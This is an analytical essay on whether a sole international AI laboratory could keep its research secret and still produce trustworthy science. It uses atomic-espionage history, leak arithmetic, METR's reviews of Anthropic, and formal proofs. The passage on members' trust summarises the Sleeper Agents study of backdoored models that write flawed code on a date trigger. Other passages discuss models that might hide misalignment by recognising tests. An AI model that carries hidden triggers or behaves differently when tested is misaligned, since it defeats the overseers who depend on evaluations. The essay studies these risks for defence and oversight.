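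The number of people who worked on the wartime atomic projects is weaker evidence that many people can keep a secret than it seems, because most of them knew too little to reveal much. According to *Soviet Atomic Espionage* (1951), a report by the US Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the American, British and Canadian projects together involved about 200,000 people, but only a few hundred knew enough to give the Soviet Union sweeping information of vital importance. Many of the rest did not know that their work had anything to do with atomic bombs. The spies who did the most damage were among the few hundred insiders.

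### Who told the Soviet Union

The most damaging of them was Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist on the British team, who offered his services to Soviet intelligence in late 1941. In New York in 1944 he worked on gaseous diffusion, which proved far better than the other two uranium enrichment processes that the Americans had built plants to try. He then spent almost two years at Los Alamos, where he passed on the method of implosion and a sketch of the bomb with its main dimensions.

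Theodore Hall, a young physicist at Los Alamos, volunteered information that helped confirm what Fuchs had sent. David Greenglass, an army machinist there, drew the moulds for the bomb's explosive lenses but could not supply a formula behind them when a Soviet official asked for it. Allan Nunn May and Bruno Pontecorvo reported on reactor work in Canada. Klehr and Haynes (2019), in *Project SOLO and the Seborers*, identified a fourth spy at Los Alamos, the army engineer Oscar Seborer.

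The authorities were slow to find these spies. Fuchs confessed in January 1950, more than eight years after he started spying. The FBI first heard of Seborer's spying from an informant in the mid-1950s, when Seborer was already living in Moscow. The project's security officers did foil several Soviet approaches in Berkeley and Chicago, and one agent worked as a hotel clerk for over two years to watch suspects, according to a wartime history that the Federation of American Scientists quotes. An AI laboratory may likewise catch some spies and still miss the important ones.

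Fuchs was able to join the Manhattan Project because Britain vouched for him. The Americans did not ask what Britain's assurance was based on, because Britain was a sovereign state. A single international laboratory would have the same difficulty questioning the assurances of every member state. After the war, a thief stole designs from a uranium-enrichment company that three European countries owned jointly. OSTI concludes that the Manhattan Project probably could not have kept spies out, because so many people sympathised with communism. Most of the spies approached the Soviet Union themselves.

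### How much time the spies saved

Historians and participants disagree about how much the spies helped, and some had reasons to exaggerate or play down that help. In the 1990s former Soviet intelligence officers claimed credit for the bomb, and the scientists angrily published the secret record to show how much they had done themselves, as History Today's *Catching Fuchs* recounts. Georgii Flerov, a Soviet bomb scientist, gives his own estimate in Salon's *The spy who changed everything* (2017). Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995) summarises the historian David Holloway's research in Soviet archives. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, and Holloway's book suggests it could have built one by 1951 or 1952 without spies.

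| Who made the estimate | Time saved | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|
| William Laurence, a New York Times science writer | 3 to 10 years | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| The committee's staff | At least 18 months | Joint Committee on Atomic Energy |
| Georgii Flerov | One or two years at most | Salon |
| David Holloway | Roughly one and a half to three years | Carnegie Quarterly |
| Department of Energy historians | At least 12 to 18 months | OSTI |
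| An unnamed recent estimate, for Fuchs alone | Six months to two years | History Today |

Apart from Laurence's guess, the estimates are roughly one to three years. The historian John Earl Haynes adds, in the Atomic Heritage Foundation's *Manhattan Project Spies*, that the information also made the Soviet bomb much cheaper, because the Soviet project could skip approaches that the Americans had tried without success.

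On Holloway's figures, perfect secrecy would have extended the American nuclear monopoly from four years to six or seven. Most of the delay came from the work of building a bomb. The Soviet Union still had to make its own plutonium, and the CIA estimated in 1950 that as many as 460,000 people were working on the project. For a sole AI laboratory, control of chips would likewise have to provide most of the delay, and secrecy would add to it.

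The Soviet Union was also slow to use the information it stole. Lavrentii Beria, who ran Stalin's secret police, suspected that the spies' reports were a trick to make the country waste money. Soviet leaders put serious resources into the bomb only after Hiroshima. Igor Kurchatov, the project's scientific director, could not tell his colleagues about the spies, so he proposed promising lines of research and let them do the work independently. Someone who stole an AI training method would have less need to trust the source, because a small team with enough chips could test the method on a small model.

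### What three newcomers worked out from public sources

In 1964 the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, asked two physicists who had recently finished their doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, to design a nuclear bomb using only public literature. The laboratory wanted to learn how far a country could get without secret information. A third physicist, Robert Selden, joined in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The National Security Archive (2025), a group that obtains and publishes declassified documents, has collected the surviving records of this "Nth Country Experiment".

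According to *Postshot Activities of the Nth Country Experiment* (Dobson, Selden and Frank, 1969), none of the three knew much about reactors or had any training in how fluids and neutrons behave. They put every question to their supervisors in writing, so nobody could give them a hint by looking surprised. They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, which was harder to design than the uranium type dropped on Hiroshima. By December 1966 they had a final design, after about three person-years of work, almost half of which they spent writing it up. Livermore told them it would have exploded with roughly the force of the Hiroshima bomb.

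Groves's advisers cut implosion from the Smyth Report, but in an experiment two decades later, three beginners worked out a usable design. People sometimes overstate what the experiment shows.

- The physicists did not have to make any plutonium. A supporting paper put the cost of a reactor and processing plants at about $60 million, with running costs of about $10 million a year.
- Livermore's staff ran calculations for them on its computers. The physicists were also in the top quarter of American doctoral graduates in their subject, and their supervisor, James Frank, doubted that any three physicists could have done it.
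- They already knew that a bomb was possible, and they could read twenty years of new publications on explosives, shock waves and reactors.
- They saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without a test explosion.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that a design may not stay secret once the science around it is public. This is a problem for a sole AI laboratory because outsiders would start with everything researchers had published before the treaty, and would know from the laboratory's products roughly what was possible. Unlike Dobson and Selden, who never exploded anything, they could also test their ideas, at least those that work in models small enough to train below the ceiling.

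### Leaks, departures and a calculation

The laboratory could lose a secret if someone stole it, if a staff member left, or if somebody else made the same discovery. Pontecorvo, the classic case of a departing scientist, vanished with his family in 1950 and went to the Soviet Union. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy did not know whether he had spied before then, but thought it made little difference, since the Soviet Union now had his knowledge and "a first-rate scientific brain". MAGIC's threat of prison and its ban on similar jobs would do little to stop someone who moved to a country outside the treaty.

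The more people who know a finding, the sooner it is likely to leak. Suppose that 5,000 staff know a finding, and that each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leaking it in any year. The chance that all of them keep quiet for a year is 0.9999 to the power of 5,000, or about 61 per cent. The chance of at least one leak is therefore about 39 per cent in the first year and about 92 per cent within five years. To keep the five-year risk to 10 per cent, the laboratory could tell only about 210 people.

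Even 1 in 10,000 a year may be optimistic. If the wartime projects had 500 real insiders and four of them spied over four years, the rate was 1 in 500 a year, twenty times higher. The war was unusual because vetting was hurried and the secrets went to an ally, so a modern laboratory might do better. But it would also employ citizens of many states, and for much longer than four years.

The calculation assumes that people act independently, which they often don't. Fuchs, Hall and Greenglass were all communists, and they spied at Los Alamos at the same time without knowing about one another's spying. If leaks come in clusters, the same average rate produces fewer years with a leak, but more people leak in each of those years. A scandal at the laboratory, or a quarrel between member states, could raise everyone's chance of leaking at once. The calculation also treats every leak as complete,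 whereas Greenglass could pass on only what a machinist understood.

### Why a method is harder to guard than weights

Model weights are easy to copy, but their size makes them harder to smuggle out. The files can run to terabytes, according to AI Frontiers' *Can the US Prevent AGI from Being Stolen?* (2025). If a laboratory limited outgoing data to one megabyte a second, stealing one terabyte over its network would take more than eleven days. The laboratory can also keep the weights on computers with no outside connection and require two people to approve any access. Few staff need to be able to copy them. Sella Nevo, who led a report on AI security for the research organisation RAND, said that most work in a laboratory would not require direct access to a frontier model's full weights.

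A training method offers none of these advantages. The better rule for balancing a model's size against its training data, which saved a lot of computation in the experiments of Gundlach and colleagues, can be stated in one sentence. Everyone who trains models with such a rule has to know it and will still know it after they leave, and no device can detect them telling someone else in conversation.

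A conversation can pass on only so much. After the Second World War, many people believed that the secret of the bomb would fit on "a few pieces of paper", as Dobson and colleagues put it, but most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. Much of the skill in designing weapons comes from practice and from the criticism of experienced colleagues. The same is probably true of training very large models. But a skilled engineer outside the laboratory could use a one-sentence hint, as Soviet physicists could use what Fuchs sent because their own research was already advanced.

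### What present security can stop

RAND's report sets out five security levels. The first, SL1, would stop amateurs and indiscriminate attacks. The fifth, SL5, would have to withstand the most capable states, whose hacking organisations can have more than 1,000 staff and spend years on one operation. Such attackers might recruit insiders, tamper with chips before delivery or deduce a model's design from a building's power use. SL5 would probably require sealed buildings, guards and checks on the origin of every component.

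The SL5 Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, from a project that brings together AI companies, data-centre operators and security specialists, states that the best current practice at frontier developers falls short of SL5. The task force thinks that without a special effort they will probably not reach it before AI can automate AI research. It wants American developers to be able to switch to SL5 within three to six months of deciding to. A sole laboratory would have an easier start in one way, since it could design its buildings for SL5 from the beginning.

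The laboratory would still have trouble keeping its findings secret if outsiders used its models. Nevo said there was no reliable way to connect an AI system to the internet and ensure that nobody could extract sensitive information from it, including its weights. Researchers have recovered parts of an OpenAI model by sending it queries, and outsiders could also use distillation, which means training their own models on the outputs of the laboratory's models. The laboratory could avoid this by keeping its best models offline, but member states would then get fewer of the economic benefits they had joined for.

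### How quickly followers catch up now

The best AI companies today have only a short lead over open models. For each major open model, Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days between a publicly available closed model first scoring as high and the open model's weights becoming public. Several of the main open models were two to six months behind at release. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best of them on 3 December 2026, matched a level that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind.

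Other measures give similar or somewhat longer gaps. Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates about 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete. *How far behind are open models?* finds four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, perhaps because developers prepared for the public tests. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they had not released.

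These figures measure how long a lead lasts rather than how long a secret lasts, since a follower can match the leader's score using its own methods. Followers today can also buy chips, hire the leader's staff and train on its models' answers, and a treaty would restrict at least the first two. A sole laboratory's lead would therefore probably last longer than a few months. The figures are more worrying as a measure of how close behind outsiders would be when the treaty began, since anyone can already download models only about three months behind the best public ones.

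### Was it discovered twice, or did it leak?

In September 2026 OpenAI published a proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. About 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), OpenAI denies having seen that work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

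Anthropic faced a similar complaint that month. It announced that about 950 of its Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists use to edit genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Mestre did not allege deliberate copying. He thought it more likely that Anthropic had understated how much people had guided the search. Anthropic told The New York Times that it had not trained Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team could not read them.

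Secrets would be short-lived if, as the companies claim, large groups of AI agents can independently reach a result that specialists have not yet published. If the complaints are right, unpublished work can also leak through rumour or through the AI tools researchers use every day. A sole laboratory could ban its staff from using outside AI tools, but rumours would be harder to stop. A rumour that a problem is solvable, or that a certain approach works, may be enough for a capable group to find the result itself.

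Outsiders can also get hints from what a laboratory stops publishing. In 1942 Flerov noticed that British and American physicists had stopped publishing on fission, and wrote to Stalin to warn him. Outsiders would expect a sole laboratory to be generally secretive, but they might learn something if it published freely on nine topics and stopped publishing on a tenth.

### Would a ban on outside research slow rediscovery?

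Outsiders would probably rediscover some of the laboratory's findings, but how many depends on what the treaty bans. MAGIC's treaty would limit the size of training runs, so universities and companies could keep looking for better methods below the limit and publishing them. Sooner or later, they would lawfully rediscover many of the laboratory's findings. MIRI's draft would also ban the most dangerous kinds of research, which would leave rediscovery to violators and countries outside the treaty.

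A research ban would also make leaks less useful. Soviet physicists got so much from Fuchs partly because they had been studying chain reactions since 1939. If few people outside the laboratory kept up their skills, fewer could use a stolen method. But downloaded AI models would keep their capabilities, and they can already help with research. A hidden project could use them in place of some of the experts it could not hire.

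AI agents may take longer to rediscover a training method than the Navier–Stokes and CRISPR cases suggest. The agents were looking for a proof in the first case and searching existing databases in the second. Testing a training method takes more computing power, which the treaty would limit.

### What delay is worth

A secret lasts until someone leaks it or outsiders rediscover it, so good security helps most when rediscovery is slow. At the earlier leak rate of 1 in 10,000 a year for each person, a method that outsiders would find for themselves in three years would stay secret for about 19 months on average if 5,000 people knew it, and about 35 months if 210 did. Restricting it to the smaller group would keep the method secret 16 months longer. If outsiders would find it within a year, the same restriction would add only about ten weeks.

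The restriction would keep the finding from colleagues who could have used or corrected it, as Condon and others complained during the war. It would make sense for a method that outsiders could find only with large experiments, but much less sense for a clever idea that several groups were already close to. How much the laboratory gains from those 16 months depends on how fast outsiders' methods are improving, and on whether its staff use the time to develop safeguards or to warn the people who would need them.

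A leak to one government also changes who the secrecy affects. From 1945 to 1949 the Soviet Union had the design of the American bomb, while most American scientists did not. Secrecy still kept the design from other countries, but no longer from the rival that worried Washington most. The Americans did not know this, and a sole laboratory might not know about a leak either. It would do better to set a review date whenever it withholds a finding than to wait for evidence of a theft.

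## Can research that outsiders may not read count as sound science?

Restricting a finding to a few hundred people also restricts who can find the mistakes in it. The argument that this makes secret research less trustworthy has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A scientific claim earns belief by surviving criticism from people who are able to check it and free to say what they find.
2. Classification removes most of those people.
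3. A secret claim has therefore usually survived less criticism than it would have in public, and deserves less belief.

Secret research tends to be less reliable than open research, but plenty of it is correct. The atomic bomb developed in secret at Los Alamos worked, and a test detonation proved it. But a claim that an AI system will behave safely may have no such conclusive test until the system fails.

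### Why criticism matters

The first premise owes much to the sociologist Robert Merton, who described four norms of science in a 1942 essay later titled *The Normative Structure of Science*. Scientists should judge a claim without regard to who made it, treat findings as common property, put the search for truth above personal gain, and withhold belief until they have examined the evidence. Merton called secrecy "the antithesis" of the second norm. He thought fraud was rare in science because other experts would scrutinize the results, not because scientists were unusually virtuous. Experts can scrutinize results only if they can see them.

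Scientists do not always follow these norms. In 1974 Ian Mitroff published interviews with 42 scientists who had studied the Apollo moon rocks, and many of them defended secrecy and stubborn loyalty to one's own theory as useful. But their secrecy was mostly temporary, because they wanted to publish first.

Publication does not guarantee criticism either. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group, reported repeating 100 psychology experiments from leading journals. It found statistically significant results in 36 per cent of the repeats, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. The papers had been public for years and few people had checked them. Still, strangers were eventually able to check them without asking the original researchers' employers for permission.

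### Can a few insiders replace many outsiders?

To illustrate the second premise, suppose a claim is equally likely to be true or false, and each critic who examines a false claim has a 10 per cent chance of spotting the error. If *n* critics work independently and find nothing, the probability that the claim is true is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.9ⁿ). That is 63 per cent after five critics and 99.5 per cent after fifty.

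Insiders may be much better critics than outsiders, because they can see the raw data and question the people who collected it. If each insider has a 40 per cent chance of spotting an error, five of them together have a 93 per cent chance, compared with 89 per cent for twenty of the weaker outsiders. On these numbers, a laboratory could keep its work secret and still have it criticised well.

Insiders often share assumptions, so they can miss the same errors. Suppose a fifth of errors lie in something that everyone at the laboratory takes for granted, such as the accuracy of an instrument. Checks by five insiders would then raise the probability that a result is correct to only 79 per cent, and no number of insiders could raise it above 83. These rates are invented, but any rate of shared error would create a ceiling. Once enough insiders have checked a result, the laboratory gains more from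 one critic with different habits than from another hundred of its own staff.

### The X-ray laser

In the early 1980s physicists at Livermore tried to build an anti-missile weapon powered by a nuclear explosion. The bomb's energy would pass into thin rods, which would emit intense beams of X-rays just before the blast destroyed them. Edward Teller, a co-founder of the laboratory, promoted the idea in Washington as part of the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's planned shield against Soviet missiles. William Broad, a New York Times reporter, tells the story in *Teller's War* (1992).

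An underground test in December 1983 seemed to show a bright beam, and Teller wrote to the president's science adviser that the project was entering its engineering phase. Roy Woodruff, who ran Livermore's weapons programme, thought this was badly overstated. He drafted a correction, but the laboratory's director would not let him send it.

The measurements were also faulty. The detectors picked up the beam from beryllium reflectors, and physicists at Los Alamos and at Livermore itself worked out that the bomb's radiation could make the reflectors give off their own signal. The laser had looked much brighter than it was. Woodruff resigned his post in October 1985, and the press reported the fault within weeks. Later tests with better instruments found a far weaker beam, and nobody built the weapon.

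People cite this as a case of secrecy protecting bad science, which is about half right. Physicists with security clearance did find the fault, but they had no way to make their criticism affect decisions, because they could not publish and the people who spoke to the White House were the project's promoters. Outside physicists, who might have asked about the detectors much sooner, had nothing to examine.

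A sole laboratory would face the same temptation if its budget depended on good news. Its internal critics would need to be able to write to the member states without the director's permission.

### Classified criticism that worked

JASON is a group of several dozen scientists, mostly university professors, who hold security clearances and spend part of each summer studying problems for the American government. In 2006 it reviewed research by Los Alamos and Livermore on whether the plutonium in nuclear warheads was deteriorating. Officials had been planning on a minimum life of 45 to 60 years. JASON concluded that the plutonium in most types of warhead would last more than 100 years, and the government published a short unclassified summary. The finding weakened the case for building replacements quickly, which some officials and both laboratories had an interest in seeing happen.

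JASON can risk reaching unwelcome conclusions because its members have other jobs and choose their own colleagues. In 2002 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, wanted to add three members it had chosen itself. JASON refused, DARPA ended JASON's contract, and another Pentagon office took over the funding (Ann Finkbeiner, *The Jasons*, 2006).

The two weapons laboratories also criticise each other's work. The United States has not exploded a nuclear weapon since 1992, so nobody can settle a doubt about a warhead by setting one off. Each laboratory therefore has a team that assesses the other's warheads with its own staff and computer programs, and the directors report every year on whether the weapons still work. The National Academies judged in 2015 that this peer review was working well, but wanted the laboratories to compete on complete designs too, which the laboratories had hardly done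 since the Cold War. The staff are rivals who would enjoy finding a mistake, and this probably improves the reviews as much as any procedure does.

A cleared panel can also answer its assigned question correctly and miss a flaw elsewhere in the system. In 1993 the American government wanted telephone makers to use the Clipper chip, which encrypted calls with a secret cipher but let the police obtain the keys. Five outside cryptographers examined the cipher in confidence and found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could defeat the chip's police-access feature, which the panel had not focused on. After the government published the cipher in 1998, outsiders broke slightly weakened versions but not the full one, so the panel had been right about the cipher.

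These examples show that classified criticism can be good enough for very serious decisions, but all of them drew on an open field. JASON's physicists and Clipper's cryptographers had trained in universities, by publishing and arguing in public. Under a ceiling on training compute, academics would never have built or studied the most advanced systems, so a sole laboratory would have trouble finding outsiders who knew enough to criticise it. It might have to train its own critics, who would then share more of its assumptions.

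### What secrecy did to later invention

Secrecy also stops outsiders from building on a finding. People who build on a finding are often its best critics, because an engineer who relies on a false result soon notices that something does not work.

The economist Daniel Gross measured part of this loss in *The Consequences of Invention Secrecy* (2019). During the Second World War, the American patent office issued secrecy orders on about 11,200 patent applications, especially in fields such as radar, electronics and synthetic materials. An order stopped examination of the application and barred the inventor from disclosing the invention or filing for a patent abroad. The government revoked the orders in bulk at the end of the war, so Gross could identify inventions that had been secret, compare them with others from the same period, and follow what the affected companies did afterwards.

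Companies that received secrecy orders shifted their patenting away from the affected fields, and the effect lasted until at least 1960. Secrecy also made it harder to turn inventions into products and reduced later invention that built on them. But it kept the sensitive technology out of public view, so it seems to have achieved its purpose.

The study is better evidence about the later use of secret inventions than about their soundness, and patents omit much of what companies know. One cause of the shift is also that a company cannot easily earn money from an invention it may not disclose, and a sole laboratory with public funding would not have that problem. But the effect lasted a worryingly long time. If a laboratory withholds a method for three years and then publishes it, the people who would have developed it may have gone into other work.

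### No second laboratory

A monopoly would weaken criticism even if the laboratory published everything. In March 1989 two chemists at the University of Utah announced that they had produced nuclear fusion in a jar at room temperature. Laboratories around the world could try to repeat the experiment because the equipment was cheap and they needed no one's permission. By early May, groups at Caltech and MIT were telling other physicists that it did not work.

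Nobody outside a sole laboratory could lawfully repeat a training run above the ceiling. Outsiders could read the laboratory's papers, look for faulty reasoning and try the methods on small models. But if the laboratory reported that a safety technique kept working at the largest scale, they would have to trust the report. CERN partly solves this problem by having two large teams, with separately designed detectors, work on its main accelerator. Each team had reason to correct the other's mistakes, and both announced the discovery of the Higgs boson in 2012.

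A sole laboratory could copy CERN by keeping two teams that do not share code or test results until both have finished. Repeating a full training run would double its cost, but a second team could test the finished model for far less. The network of coordinated laboratories that Hausenloy and colleagues suggested for MAGIC would separate the teams further. In either case, the teams would still answer to the same governing body and would probably use much of the same training data, so they would miss some of the same errors.

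### What METR saw at Anthropic

In AI, the closest current example of criticism by reviewers with access to confidential research is the work of METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced models. In 2026 it reviewed several of Anthropic's claims about risk, with growing access to the company's private information.

In May METR (2026) published a review of Anthropic's argument that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR found that the company had counted a missing answer in a staff survey as a "no", and that the survey was weak evidence even without this error. Judging by Anthropic's report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion, but it agreed because of evidence that had emerged since the release of the model, Claude Opus 4.6. METR's own tests had suggested that the model could not automate research in key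 fields, and nobody had publicly reported it doing so. Much of this evidence would not have existed without a public release.

The October review covered misalignment, meaning that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but removed nothing. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, as Anthropic said, though mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples missing from the public version, they also thought Anthropic's monitoring was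 weaker than the public evidence suggested.

On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it was giving six METR staff nearly the same access as its own risk team and that it would have no veto over publication of METR's risk analysis, according to the Japanese news report *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

In its most ambitious study, METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work, which took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff eleven weeks, from August to October. METR held around fifteen interviews and examined data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. It took no payment, though Anthropic let it use its models for free. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) notes that METR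 did not ask to try the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a multiple of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI accounted for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. In its companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the company's July models were low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

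Readers of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) cannot check most of its reasoning. According to the report, Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could say where a redaction mattered, and it listed the kinds of evidence it had seen but could not describe, including estimates of algorithmic progress, forecasts, and details of what might slow the research down.

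| Evidence | What the public can see |
|---|---|
| Growth in Anthropic's combined test score since October 2025 | 1.9 times the earlier rate (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| The same estimate under other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| The estimate with all developers' models included | 1.4 times |
| Algorithmic progress, intermediate measures, bottlenecks and forecasts | That METR saw them, but not what they showed |

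Someone with only the public figures could reasonably believe the acceleration was small. METR had a better basis for its answer, and an outsider who accepts "about twice" is mostly trusting METR's judgement. A parliamentary committee had asked for the full text. Pip White, who heads Anthropic's British and Irish business, acknowledged to the committee that the redactions make it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off (White, 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*).

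Access to the private version was still worth having, because only a reader with both versions could have noticed the difference in emphasis. Anthropic's public risk report in August said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version put its central estimate just below two and added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied 1.97. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, wanted fewer redactions but would accept them if the alternative was no report.

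METR was also frank about the pressures on it. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, so a colleague without that conflict checked their work. Before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety research. METR acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions.

That last pressure would be much greater with a sole laboratory. METR has other companies to study, and earlier in 2026 it assessed Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI together. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from marked exceptions, the companies had withheld nothing important to its conclusions. An evaluator that fell out with the only laboratory would have nothing left to evaluate, and could not compare the laboratory's methods with a competitor's. The laboratory's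 reason for redaction would also change, since "other developers" would mean violators and governments outside the treaty. Some of what Anthropic removed, such as forecasts, might then be safe to publish.

### Why proofs are easier to trust

In the same autumn, outsiders were able to check two important results from OpenAI even though the company kept the AI systems that produced them private. On 26 October it released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. A committee of five outside experts accepted the proof in November. It solves half of one of the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of questions in mathematics. In October OpenAI published a faster method for multiplying large matrices (tables of numbers), and outside researchers have since independently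 proved that it works. A second paper in November proved that no method can do fundamentally better, as Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026).

A mathematician who wants a computer to check a proof writes it in a formal language such as Lean. A small program, which anyone can run, then confirms that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. Readers still have to trust that program and confirm, where useful with an expert's help, that the formal statement means what its authors say it means. But they don't have to trust OpenAI, because the check doesn't depend on the author's honesty, the number of earlier wrong attempts or the model's training data.

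A claim that a model is safe differs from this in nearly every respect. Nobody has written down "safe" as a formal statement. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) points out that there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to undermine human control. Companies report scores on tests of behaviour, but it is hard to tell whether training has only taught the models to do well on those tests. Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, concludes that the evidence should be public, because nobody can develop safety standards from judgements that others cannot examine.

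Safety evidence also comes from samples. If a model passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, testers can be 95 per cent confident only that it fails less than about 3 times in 10,000. It could still fail about 300,000 times in a billion requests. Even this limit assumes that real use resembles the tests and that the model behaves the same way when it recognises a test.

One of the main claims in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that severe hidden misalignment across a model's behaviour is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim, including experience with earlier models and a direct assessment of the new ones. Two of the four show only that such misalignment is "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four lines can make a strong case if they are independent, but they can all fail at once if each depends on models not hiding their behaviour during tests. Anthropic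 lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A critic would need to see the details of all four to judge how independent they are.

A sole laboratory could therefore keep its methods secret and still publish mathematical results that deserve full confidence. It could do the same for a few narrow safety claims, for instance by proving that a program controlling access to model weights follows its specification. Secrecy damages credibility most where the evidence is a matter of judgement, as it is for most claims about AI safety. However, the laboratory might want to withhold a faster method of matrix multiplication that worked at practical sizes, even though anyone could check it, because training consists largely of that operation.

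### Recruitment and credit

Scientists care about publication partly because they build careers on it. In *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), the economist Scott Stern compared the multiple job offers that individual young biologists had received, which let him control for differences in talent. Employers that let researchers publish tended to offer lower salaries, which suggests that scientists give up money for the freedom to publish. A secret laboratory would have to pay more for the same people, or accept those who care less about outside criticism.

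Money would not solve the whole problem, because a researcher who left after ten years of classified work would have little published work to show a university, and MAGIC's rules would forbid a similar job elsewhere. Young scientists would have the most to lose, since older ones could already have a reputation when they joined. The laboratory might do better to offer temporary posts in its more open programmes first, and classified work later to those who chose it.

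Researchers who work in secret can also lose the credit for their discoveries. In the early 1970s James Ellis, Clifford Cocks and Malcolm Williamson of the British intelligence agency GCHQ devised the main ideas of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate securely without first sharing a secret key. American academics rediscovered the ideas, published them from 1976 and became famous. GCHQ acknowledged its staff's work in December 1997, a few weeks after Ellis had died. The academics' versions came into use worldwide, while GCHQ had done little with its own.

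Open publication lets people object to unfair credit, though it does not ensure fair credit. *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory* (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committee that accepted the proof said OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work behind it. The committee could see this because it could read the proof, whereas nobody outside a classified project can tell whose published work the project used.

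Internal journals would help somewhat. American intelligence and weapons agencies have long run classified ones, so that staff can at least earn a reputation among cleared colleagues. A laboratory could also record who found what without revealing it. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and two years later printed the solution. The modern equivalent is a cryptographic hash, a short code that anyone who has a document can calculate from it, but that does not reveal its contents. If the laboratory published the hash of each secret paper on the day its authors finished it, they could later prove that they had written it by then, and critics could confirm that nobody had since improved its predictions.

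## Would secrecy erode the trust of member states?

A single laboratory could keep its findings from the public and still share all of them with every member state. It could also share them in full with only two or three powerful members and give the others summaries. The difference would matter greatly to a government that had given up its own advanced AI to join, though a university researcher would be shut out either way.

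MAGIC's design could either build or erode member states' trust. Hausenloy and colleagues present it as an improvement on today, when a few companies know far more about AI than governments do, and they want an early and credible promise that all countries can take part. But their proposed limits on who does the most advanced research, and their vetting of its findings, would also apply to members. A small member might know as little about MAGIC's work as it now knows about the companies' work.

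### What a member needs to know

Members would probably most fear a model with a hidden loyalty, one that behaves normally until it gets a chance to favour one government or person. Forethought would forbid its project to build AI that is loyal to any single country or person, but members would need evidence that the builders had obeyed. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic showed in *Sleeper Agents* (2024) how hard that evidence is to get. They trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour, and a tester who never mentioned 2024 would have seen secure code. A government that ran its tax system on the laboratory's models would want to know who had chosen the training data and who could have added to it.

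A member would also need to hear about accidents and alarming test results in time to act, even if they embarrassed the host country. And it would want to know that nobody was holding back benefits. Under Forethought's proposal, members would receive profits in proportion to their investment, but the laboratory could still keep its best model for internal use, or let the host's agencies use it a year early. A member that saw only the released models could not detect this, so it would need a list of every model trained and everyone who had used each one.

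Little of this information would help a member build advanced AI on its own. The exception is the search for hidden loyalties, which might require access to the training data and records. The laboratory could therefore tell members a lot about its conduct while keeping most of its methods secret. The dispute between the United States and Britain in the 1940s was over methods, which is partly why it took so long to settle.

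### How the United States cut Britain off

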